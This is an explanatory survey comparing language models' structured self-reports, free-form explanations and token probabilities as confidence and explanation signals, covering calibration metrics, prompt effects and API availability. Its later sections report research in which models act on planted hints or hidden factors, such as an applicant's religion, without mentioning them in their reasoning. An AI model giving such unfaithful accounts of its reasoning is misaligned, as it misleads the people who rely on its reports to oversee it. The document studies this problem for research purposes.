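# Structured self-reports from language models, compared with free-form explanations and token probabilities

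## Three ways to ask a model about its choice

A structured self-report is a record with fixed fields and allowed values in which a language model states what answer it chose, how confident it is, which other options it considered and why it chose as it did. Two older sources provide some of the same information: free-form explanations, in which the model accounts for its answer in ordinary prose, and the probabilities the model computes while producing the answer. People use these sources to decide whether to act on an answer or pass it to a human reviewer, and researchers use them to study how the model arrived at it, but the sources sometimes conflict.

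All three start from the same machinery. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network reads the text so far and computes a score $f_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}},$$

which are all positive and add up to 1. The software then takes one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The *token probability* of a token is the probability the model assigns to it as the next one. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out a consequence: an answer is a series of small choices, each conditioned on the ones before, and no quantity in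 the series gives the probability that the answer as a whole is correct.

The model produces everything it writes through this loop, including the letter of a multiple-choice answer, a paragraph of explanation, and the field names and digits of a filled-in form.

### One question, three sources

Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest day and offers four options: Mars (A), Jupiter (B), Saturn (C) and Earth (D). The right answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in just under ten hours; Saturn takes a little longer. The model's figures below are invented for illustration.

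Just before the model writes its answer letter, the token probabilities are .80 for B, .12 for C, .05 for A and .03 for D. When asked to explain its choice in prose, the model writes: "Jupiter has the shortest day, because it rotates once in about ten hours. Saturn comes close, while Mars and Earth take far longer." When asked for a structured report, it enters B as its choice and adds a *stated distribution*, which gives a probability for each option.

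If the user asks the model the same question a hundred times, it answers B 78 times, C 14 times, A six times and D twice. These frequencies are the model's *answer distribution*, which serves as a yardstick.

| Option | Token probability | Answers in 100 samples | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Mars) | .05 | 6 | .10 |
| B (Jupiter) | .80 | 78 | .60 |
| C (Saturn) | .12 | 14 | .25 |
| D (Earth) | .03 | 2 | .05 |

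The first two columns of figures differ by no more than chance would explain. A hundred draws at a probability of .80 have a standard deviation of four, so 78 is an ordinary result. The match is close because the model answers immediately with a single letter. If it reasoned in prose first, each run could reach the letter by a different route, and the probabilities in any one run need not match the frequencies over many. The stated distribution ranks the options in the same order but is flatter, with B 18 points lower than in the samples. The prose explanation has no number to compare, and its phrase "comes close" describes the planets, so a reader can only guess whether it also describes the model's doubt.

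### What a report can be right about

Whether .60 is a bad figure depends on what it estimates. It could be the probability that Jupiter is the right answer, or how often the model would answer B if asked again. The sampled answers are direct evidence of how often the model would answer B, but only indirect evidence of whether Jupiter is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

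Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) put 100 trivia questions to models from two families and sampled three additional answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three additional answers repeated the error. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors. For those questions, a report of "I would give this answer every time" would have been a roughly accurate prediction of the model's behaviour but no help in telling whether the answer was correct.

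A report may also concern the cause of the answer inside the model. Suppose the model in the example favours the second item in any list. An experimenter could find out by moving Jupiter to position D. If the model still answers B, position drove the choice, and the ten-hour rotation, though a fact about Jupiter, was not the model's reason for choosing it. *Faithfulness* is agreement between a report and what produced the model's behaviour, whether or not the answer is correct. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. An explanation can be readable and persuasive, as the one about Jupiter is, and still misstate the decision process.

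A model's structured report about internal causes can be uninformative in one field and slightly informative in another. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) intervened in the internal computation of eight models on some trials, ran sham trials as a control, and collected fixed-format reports on whether a change had occurred. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reported no change on all 94 intervention trials and all 96 sham trials. Its answers were therefore right about half the time but did not distinguish the two kinds of trial. However, the confidence it attached to those answers predicted somewhat better than chance which ones were correct.

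Each of these targets also needs its own kind of evidence. Assessing correctness requires an answer key, which the model cannot supply for itself, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their discussion of calibration in *Position*. Assessing behaviour requires only more samples. To assess causes, an experimenter has to change something in the prompt or inside the network and see whether the report changes with it.

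### Scoring a confidence

Most of the measured evidence concerns the first target, correctness, and three terms recur in it.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives fifty answers with 80% confidence each, forty should be right, and if only thirty are, the model is overconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so the .60 on Jupiter alone is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

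*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect score is zero. For example, suppose a model gives 90% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 60% to another five, of which two are right. The gaps are .10 and .20, so the ECE is .15.

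*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six of the same ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, lower in two, and ties in ten. That gives (12 + 5) / 24, or .71. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The faint signal in the introspection experiment above had an AUROC of .647.

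A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. If all ten answers are given a score of 60%, the ECE falls to zero because six of the ten are right, but the AUROC drops to .5 because identical scores can't rank the answers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a scorer that assigns the average success rate to everything, and got an ECE of .00 with an AUROC of .50. Halving the original scores in the ten-answer example raises the ECE to .225 but leaves the AUROC at .71.

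This also happens outside simulations. Alves and Vermeersch had a model of two billion parameters fill in a confidence score next to its answer. The field's ECE, .07, tied for the lowest among the eight methods they compared, but its scores were close to chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Over 10,705 answers, the scores took only eight distinct values. When they kept only answers scored above .5, 82% were right, against 80% with no filter. This was one small model and nearly all the questions came from one reading-comprehension dataset, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere. But a low ECE can hide poor ranking in other settings too, and a reader who saw only the ECE here would have thought the field excellent.

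### Why use a form at all

Free-form explanations are hard to compare. If two models both write that Saturn "comes close", somebody has to judge whether they express the same doubt, and make a new judgment for each further question. Structured records can be compared by subtraction, for example when one gives Saturn a probability of .25 and another gives it .14. A program can also reject a record whose probabilities do not add up to 1, or whose chosen option is not the one with the highest probability. Engineers also like structured records because typed and bounded fields fit into logs and dashboards, a benefit described in the documentation of dottxt, a software vendor.

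The fields can also hold verbal categories instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed each model a four-option question and the model's own earlier answer, then had it pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of ten percentage points.

Token probabilities are also not always available, because many companies serve their models over a network and do not release them. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes most deployed models this way. For such models, *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) instead uses repeated sampling and asks for a confidence from 0 to 100. But *I-CALM* (2026) obtained token probabilities for GPT-4o mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's own interface. It compared the probability of the chosen answer letter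 with the confidence the model reported.

Where token probabilities are available, a form can make them more useful by marking which part of the output is the answer. Alves and Vermeersch got an AUROC of .80 when they averaged the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) over the answer field alone. When they averaged over everything the model wrote, including the form's punctuation and a longer answer in prose, the AUROC fell to .64.

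The main worry is that a number in a field is still generated text. *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains models to state their confidence, explains that after the words "Confidence: " the network scores its whole vocabulary, as at any other step, including the tokens for 0 to 100. The "80" that appears is one pick from that list and has a token probability of its own. No step copies the .80 that the network assigned to the letter B into the form, and the model in the example wrote .60. The network may still draw on the same internal signal when it fills in the confidence field, or on a separate evaluation of the answer, but the form cannot guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

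Different ways of asking a model for its confidence can give weakly related answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) elicited confidence in three formats: an integer from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. The correlations between formats were .126, −.069 and .247, though they should be strong if the formats measured one stable quantity. Of 15,000 integer reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 26.8% of those cases the model passed when given the choice. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that was at least 90% confident should never have passed.

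Stated confidence can also be less well calibrated than token probability on the same questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models tested got 16% to 29% of answers right on a hard ten-option benchmark, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was .286 to .582 higher for stated confidence than for token probabilities.

But generated text can carry information, sometimes a good deal. Meyer and colleagues had each model return an answer and a confidence together, and the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of .956 for one model and .937 for the other. Agreement among the extra samples had AUROCs of only .765 and .790. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so these figures are uncertain, but they still suggest that the confidence field is informative.

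### A scattered literature and no common format

Little research uses the name "structured self-reports", because the work is spread across several fields with separate vocabularies. Studies of confidence use the terms verbalized or linguistic confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a paper on honesty training, lists this kind of confidence beside estimates from token probabilities and from the consistency of repeated answers. Researchers on introspection ask whether models can describe their own behaviour or internal mechanisms. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, connects that work with training models to "confess" their shortcomings, and adds that explanations obtained merely by asking are not guaranteed to be faithful. Pres and colleagues group calibration, introspection and faithful reasoning together as self-description, and sort the tasks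 by whether the model describes its mechanisms, behaviour, uncertainty or weights.

There appears to be no accepted standard for such a record, but there are proposals. In *MARC*, c4tz (2026) proposes a record for disclosing uncertainty, with separate entries for how capable the system seems before it answers, how confident it is afterwards, and what that confidence is about. *MARC* is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months (this version on 4 November 2026), and not an Internet Standard. As it notes, one system's "high" confidence need not mean the same as another's unless both publish their thresholds and calibration, a problem any standard would face. A second draft, the IETF's *Testimony Record* (2026), defines different entries, including belief, evidence, conflict and decision. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*,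 Solozobov (2026) proposes another format, for automated decision systems generally, arguing that no single logging format captures how a decision came about.

No published study appears to grade all three sources on the same decisions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, reviewed twelve comparisons of stated confidence with probability-based signals. Such comparisons are delicate because an answer's token score changes with the prompt around it. One of the twelve also includes hedges in words, but none tests whether an explanation is faithful. The review was targeted, and Kim and Kang don't claim it is complete. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) covers two of the sources. One of its prompts requires a confidence and an answer letter on exactly two lines, and another asks for a short rationale before the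 letter.

*Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a three-way comparison. In it, a model plays a customer with a given purchase history and makes a yes-or-no decision. The experimenters measured the token probability of "yes", first without written reasoning, then after the model had written two to four sentences of it. Separately, they asked the model to state a likelihood from 0 to 100. The design isolates how writing a rationale changes the probability, but it doesn't test whether the rationale is true of the model. One model's interface hid its token probabilities, so the plain token score was missing for that model.

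## What token probabilities measure

A token score is a single confidence figure for a whole answer, computed from the probabilities of its tokens. For a one-token answer such as the letter B, the score can be that token's probability. A longer answer needs a rule for combining several probabilities, and different rules can give very different scores.

### Combining the probabilities

Take an answer of two tokens, with probabilities .9 and .5. Their product is .45. For an answer of $n$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$, the product is

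$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}),$$

which is the probability that the model would write exactly this string if it sampled at random. The product falls with every added token. Ten tokens at .95 each give .60, although the model had little doubt at any step.

The geometric mean removes the effect of length by taking the $n$th root:

$$P(y \mid x)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right).$$

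The two-token answer now scores $\sqrt{.45}$, or .67, and the ten-token answer scores .95, but the score is no longer the probability of any event. A plain average of .9 and .5 gives .70, close to the geometric mean, but the two differ more when one token is very unlikely. For .9 and .1, the plain average is .50 and the geometric mean is .30.

How much the scoring rule affects calibration depends on the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) scored each answer option in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, by the sum and by the average of its token log-probabilities, which correspond to the product and the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was .576 with the sum and .383 with the average. For Phi-2, it was .131 with the sum and .134 with the average.

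Option letters raise a different question, because a model can put some of its probability on tokens that aren't options at all. Suppose that the planet question from the previous section gets .40 for B, .06 for A, .03 for C and .01 for D, and that the other .50 goes to opening words such as "The". The raw score of B is .40. Dividing by the total for the allowed letters gives

$$\frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})+P(\text{C})+P(\text{D})} = \frac{.40}{.50} = .80,$$

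which is how often the model would pick B if it had to begin with a letter. Researchers report calibration for both versions under the same name. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* computed both for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the ECE differed by .149 on average. In the most extreme case it was .891 with the raw probability and .066 with the normalised one.

### Wordings and first tokens

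The product of the token probabilities is the probability of one exact wording, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the planet question is asked without answer options, the model might write "Jupiter" with probability .50, "It's Jupiter" with .25 and "The planet Jupiter" with .15. It would then give the right answer 90% of the time, but no single wording would have a probability above .50.

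For very short answers, researchers can add up the probabilities of the variants. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* has a model judge an answer true or false, and sums the probabilities of "True" with and without a leading space or capitals. Longer answers have too many variants to list, so researchers sample many answers and group them by meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, used a measure of this kind and found that base models (models trained only to predict the next token, before any training as assistants) are well calibrated about what their answers mean. The whole distribution therefore holds good information about meaning that the probability of a single string may not reflect.

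Kim and Kang measured how much wording matters. They took questions that models had already answered and scored the dataset's reference answer in place of the model's own. On questions the models got right, their own wording averaged .833 and the reference answer .460, although both were correct.

Some evaluations avoid combining probabilities by looking only at the first token, which works as long as the answer comes first. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested five models on ARC-Challenge with a prompt that asked for reasoning, using a program that scored only the first character of each response. Many responses began with a word such as "The" or "Looking", so the program marked them wrong regardless of their final answer. Measured accuracy fell from .705–.897 to .098–.198. Searching the same responses for a stated final answer recovered 93.8% of the loss on average, and appending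 "Final answer:" to each response and having the model pick a letter recovered all of it. These figures are for accuracy, but a probability taken at the same position has the same defect because it measures the choice of an opening word.

### After written reasoning

Reading the probability at the final answer instead mostly measures whether the answer follows from the model's reasoning. For example, once a model has written "8 − 7 =", the token "1" is almost certain, even if subtracting 7 from 8 was the wrong thing to do.

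*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with three to eight billion parameters on three sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and the harder GSMHard). Its abstract closely matches that of *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. For both Qwen3 models, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer tokens equalled one minus the accuracy on every set, to within .001. A score of 1 for every answer would produce that result.

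They compared this score with three alternatives. The first averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, reasoning included. The second, p(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and divides the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False". The third, Monte Carlo dropout, reruns the calculation with random parts of the network switched off and measures how far the probabilities of the answer tokens vary. The ECEs for two of the models were:

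| Model and problems | Accuracy | Answer tokens | All tokens | p(True) | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | .824 | .166 | .053 | .097 | .149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | .350 | .622 | .457 | .333 | .152 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | .958 | .042 | .006 | .035 | .043 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | .810 | .190 | .144 | .183 | .028 |

Averaging over all tokens gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Ma and colleagues explain this with a plot of the running average for Llama-3.1-8B. The average starts at the same level for responses with right and wrong answers, then tends to rise for the right ones and fall for the wrong ones. Small differences across many tokens add up to indicate an error that no single token reveals. On GSMHard, the geometric mean did better than the plain average for every model, which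 suggests that an occasional improbable step is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

Some of the ECEs on the easier problems may be low because the score is high everywhere, rather than because it tracks accuracy. The DeepSeek model in the study got 65.0% of GSM8K right, with an ECE of .253 for the all-token average, and 32.0% of GSMHard, with an ECE of .588. If it was overconfident throughout, its average score was accuracy plus ECE, or .90 on GSM8K and .91 on GSMHard, so the score barely changed while accuracy fell by about half. A score that stays near .9 looks well calibrated on problems that the model gets right about 90% of the time.

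Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but it needs about five passes through the network and a dropout rate tuned for each model and dataset. The computation for p(True) is easier to reduce. Ma and colleagues put the true-or-false question directly after the original response, so the model didn't have to process everything again. This reduced the number of tokens to process by 88%, with a comparable ECE.

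A poorly calibrated score can also be corrected afterwards, using some answers known to be right or wrong. Isotonic regression fits a curve from score to accuracy that never slopes downward, and it cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens on GSMHard from .622 to .064. Fifty labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement. However, the curve can't separate right from wrong answers that have the same score, so where nearly every score is close to 1, it lowers the ECE without improving the ranking. The curves also don't transfer reliably, and one fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on the same problems by .458.

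How a model is trained after pretraining also affects how reliable its confidence is. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, raised the average AUROC of Qwen3-4B's confidence from .806 to .879 and cut its calibration error from .163 to .034. GRPO and DPO, which train on rewards or preferences, made the confidence less reliable. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on mathematics and found that the best method depended on the point in the response. On-policy distillation, in which a model generates output and learns from a teacher's assessment of it, gave the most useful confidence before any reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning gave the best signal for deciding when to stop reasoning.

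### The text before the answer

Comparisons of token scores with stated confidence have reached conflicting conclusions. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, Mistral and two versions of GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. Each model answered factual questions and labelled its answers "certain" or "uncertain". The researchers also used a cut-off to sort the token scores into the same two categories. The labels based on token scores matched whether the answer was correct more often than the stated labels did. For Llama 2, they matched in 73% of cases, compared with 45% for the stated labels.

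That margin makes the token scores look better than they are. Llama 2 got only 30% of the questions right, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have matched 70% of the time. Ni and colleagues had also chosen the cut-off for the token scores using labelled questions from the same dataset, and the stated labels had no such advantage. The result for the GPT-3.5 chat model is more convincing. Its token scores matched 67% of the time and its stated labels 53%, while always saying "uncertain" would have matched 58%.

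A larger comparison the following year found the opposite. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that confidence expressed in words had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than token probabilities across models and tasks.

Kim and Kang tested how much such conclusions depend on the prompt that precedes the answer when the token score is computed. They used five open models of seven to nine billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and four question-answering datasets, which makes 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. In every setting, they prompted the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then held the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and varied the text before the answer. For each text, they fed the answer back to the model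 and took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

The token score had an average AUROC of .568 after the bare question, not far above guessing, and .757 in the prompt where the model had produced the answer. It was higher in the original prompt in all 20 settings. Stated confidence had an AUROC of .702 in both comparisons because the same ratings were used. It therefore appears to rank answers better than the token score when the bare question is used, but usually worse when the original prompt is used. Based on point estimates, the better source changed in 13 settings. In eight of these, the 95% intervals excluded a tie with both prompts.

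The winner by ECE also changed in eight of the 20 settings, although the token score's average ECE hardly moved, from .309 to .308. The scores themselves changed much more. Their mean was .149 after the bare question, where they were too low in 18 settings, and .732 in the original prompt, where they were too high in all 20. Which context gives the lower ECE therefore depends largely on how accurate the model is.

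The effect also appears in larger models. Kim and Kang repeated the test with four of them, up to 72 billion parameters, and the AUROC rose in every setting. With base models, it rose in nine of 20 cases.

The original prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, and Kim and Kang separated them by adding the parts of the prompt one at a time. They did this with two markers in front of the answer, "Answer:" and "Guess:". The average AUROCs of the token score were:

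| Prompt | After "Answer:" | After "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | .549 | .611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | .722 | .719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | .742 | .759 |
| Full confidence prompt | .709 | .757 |

Most of the gain comes from the instruction to answer briefly. Asking for a probability does not improve the ranking, since it lowers the AUROC by .002 after "Guess:" and by .033 after "Answer:". A likely reason for the gain is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. A chat model that sees only a question would often begin with a full sentence, which makes a bare "Jupiter" improbable whether it is right or wrong. Once the prompt asks for a short guess, the probability of "Jupiter" depends more on the choice of planet.

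Answers also score higher under the original prompt if the model produced them with that prompt. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question using the short-guess instruction. The two answers had almost the same average score when they followed the bare question, but in the confidence prompt, the answer produced with that prompt scored .187 higher. A cut-off chosen for a model's own answers will therefore be too strict for answers from elsewhere. When a model scores its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend using the prompt that produced them.

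They turn the results into a checklist for anyone who publishes such a comparison:

- the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer, and confirmation that the score and the correctness label refer to that same answer;
- the full text in front of the answer when the token score was computed, including the chat template, and where the answer starts;
- how the token probabilities were combined;
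- the rule for marking an answer correct;
- a ranking measure such as AUROC beside the ECE, and how the ECE was estimated;
- intervals for the difference, with a winner named only where they support one;
- the source and exact wording of any answer that the model was given to rate.

Some of these matter more than others. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer moved the ECE difference between the two sources by .181 when the token score came from the bare question, but by only .005 when it came from the original prompt. Changing the ECE estimator moved the difference by at most .027 on average. Published work covers some of them. Of 15 comparisons in the studies Kim and Kang reviewed, 11 explicitly state the text that precedes the answer.

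The context can't explain every disagreement, though. By Kim and Kang's reading, both Ni and colleagues and Tao and colleagues took token scores from prompts that also asked for confidence, but they reached opposite conclusions. The two studies also used different models, tasks and forms of stated confidence.

### Where token scores do well

A token score often ranks answers well when it is computed in the prompt that produced them. In Kim and Kang's main test, token scores computed this way had an average AUROC of .757, higher than that of stated confidence. When they repeated the test with answers from the short-guess instruction, the average was .775 for token scores computed in the prompt that had produced those answers.

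Multiple-choice questions suit token scores well because a single-letter answer has no alternative wordings and the prompt already asks for one. Kim and Kang reran two of their datasets in this format. Changing the context moved the AUROC difference between sources by .043 on average, compared with .189 in the main test, and the source with the higher AUROC never changed. Qwen3.5-9B was less stable, with shifts of .173 and .122.

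Token probabilities can also reflect difficulty that stated confidence does not. On the hard ten-option benchmark mentioned earlier from *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of .085 for its normalised letter probabilities, against .625 for its stated confidence. But this varies by model, and Gemma-3-4B had an ECE of .497 even with token probabilities.

### Which interfaces return them

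Anyone who runs an open model can read all of its token probabilities. Users of a closed model see only what the company's API returns, usually the log-probabilities of the chosen token and a few alternatives.

OpenAI's interface has returned token probabilities for some models but not others. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user requested the 20 most probable tokens from gpt-4.1-nano, which doesn't reason before answering, and got them. A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, reports that no reasoning model had offered token probabilities since o1-preview, and a sample reply from gpt-5 in Microsoft's documentation has an empty log-probability field. Some later models return them when the user switches reasoning off. This worked for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 according to the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, and for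 gpt-5.4 but not gpt-5.4-mini according to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. It isn't possible with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, since OpenAI's model guide lists no setting without reasoning.

Anthropic and Google both offer interfaces that accept requests written for OpenAI's. The Chinese edition of Anthropic's documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field in replies as always empty. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, says the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a program that asks for log-probabilities may get no error message. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply to Jiri_Podivin said that Gemini's compatible interface did not yet support them. Google's native interface may differ. The forum posts record what individual users found at the time, and the companies may have changed the behaviour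 since.

One of these limits directly affects structured self-reports. The user who got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 wanted to use them as a confidence score for classification labels while the interface enforced a fixed output format. With the format enforced, the list of log-probabilities came back empty. A second request without the enforced format would return them, but if its prompt differed from the first, the score could change for the reasons Kim and Kang describe.

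## What free-form explanations show and leave out

When an interface doesn't show token probabilities, a user can ask the model to explain its answer in prose. The model may write the explanation after the answer, as a justification, or before it, as step-by-step reasoning (a *chain of thought*). Sun points out that these explanations can go beyond the words of the question, unlike explanations that only highlight parts of the input. They can therefore include considerations that nobody thought to ask about.

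In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a poker-playing model put its chance of winning a hand at .42 and correctly restated the rule to raise if that chance was above .217. It then described the hand as having "marginal strength" and did not raise. A form with fields for the chance, the threshold and the action would have recorded the contradiction but not the judgment that the hand was marginal. Only an experiment could confirm that this judgment changed the action. Misapplied rules like this made up 33.4% of the interpretable errors by Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and 8.4% of those by another model.

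Prose can also reveal that a model misunderstood the question. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked models what probability various phrases stand for. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1%. The number alone would not have shown that the model had answered a different question, but in the record's field for reasons it had written about how rarely the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

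Finally, prose can qualify a claim. A model might write that Jupiter has the shortest day "if a day means one full rotation", or that it is sure about Jupiter but not about which planet comes second. An entry of .60 for Jupiter can't include these qualifications, so a reader can't tell whether the remaining .40 reflects doubt about astronomy or about the wording of the question.

Free-form explanations are weak evidence about a model in two respects: they can leave out what influenced its answer, and they are hard to compare with one another.

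### The hint test

Researchers look for omissions by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The features swayed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. With the planet question from earlier, the test would go like this:

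1. Ask the question as it stands and record the answer, Jupiter (B).
2. Pick a wrong option, say Saturn (C), and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model now answers C.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, read the reasoning and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of cases with an acknowledgement. It counts only cases where the hint changed the answer, because otherwise there was no influence to report. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning includes an acknowledgement in ten of them, the score is 25%.

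*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested whether models acknowledged in their reasoning the hints they had used to answer multiple-choice questions. The questions came from two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, and the six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, a claim about the model's own earlier answer, and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign that a model had disclosed the hint. When reinforcement learning made a model rely on hints more often, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

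Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026, with 498 questions. Hints given in words changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs that contained one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

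These rates are much higher than the ones from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and scored 39% in the 2025 study and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the tests.

There appear to be no published rates for the closed frontier models of 2026. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test works less well as models get stronger, because strong models rarely fall for the hints and few cases remain after step 3. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithful reasoning at the time.

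A model can also choose the hinted answer by chance, particularly when there are only four options. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, and keeps only those that the model answers correctly without the hint. A switch to the hinted wrong answer is then harder to attribute to the model's own mistakes.

Models also acknowledge hints less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so they had little reason to discuss anything else. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

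### Is an omission a false report?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. It has to compress a computation spread across the whole network into a few sentences, so it will lose something. If the hint is left out because of compression, it should appear in some of the explanations when the model writes many.

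Researchers drew 128 responses to each question from three small models, kept those in which the answer changed to the one a hint suggested, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance came close to .9 for Gemma-3-4B with 16 explanations but stayed below .5 for two Llama models. Extra explanations made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or when black squares marked the suggested option. Compression may therefore account for some omissions, but probably not those involving metadata or black squares. Someone who reads only one explanation may also not learn of the hint, even if another of the 16 would have mentioned it.

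Omissions also occur without a planted answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but never appear in its reasoning. In one example, adding a sentence about a loan applicant's religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the finances were identical. The model never mentioned religion in its reasoning. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version, and in the other it found that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who read only that one.

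Models can fail to report even the influence of their own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted artificial thoughts into models' reasoning, such as one about avoiding Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The models followed these thoughts in their outputs but did not disclose that they had.

### Rules that models follow but cannot state

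A rule that a model has picked up from examples is harder to report than a hint in the prompt, because the model could quote the hint but has to put the rule into words for the first time.

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) had models sort texts by simple rules, then asked those that sorted well to explain the rule. GPT-3 failed completely on seven of ten rules, even after further training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did far better, so the failure was partly a limit of early models.

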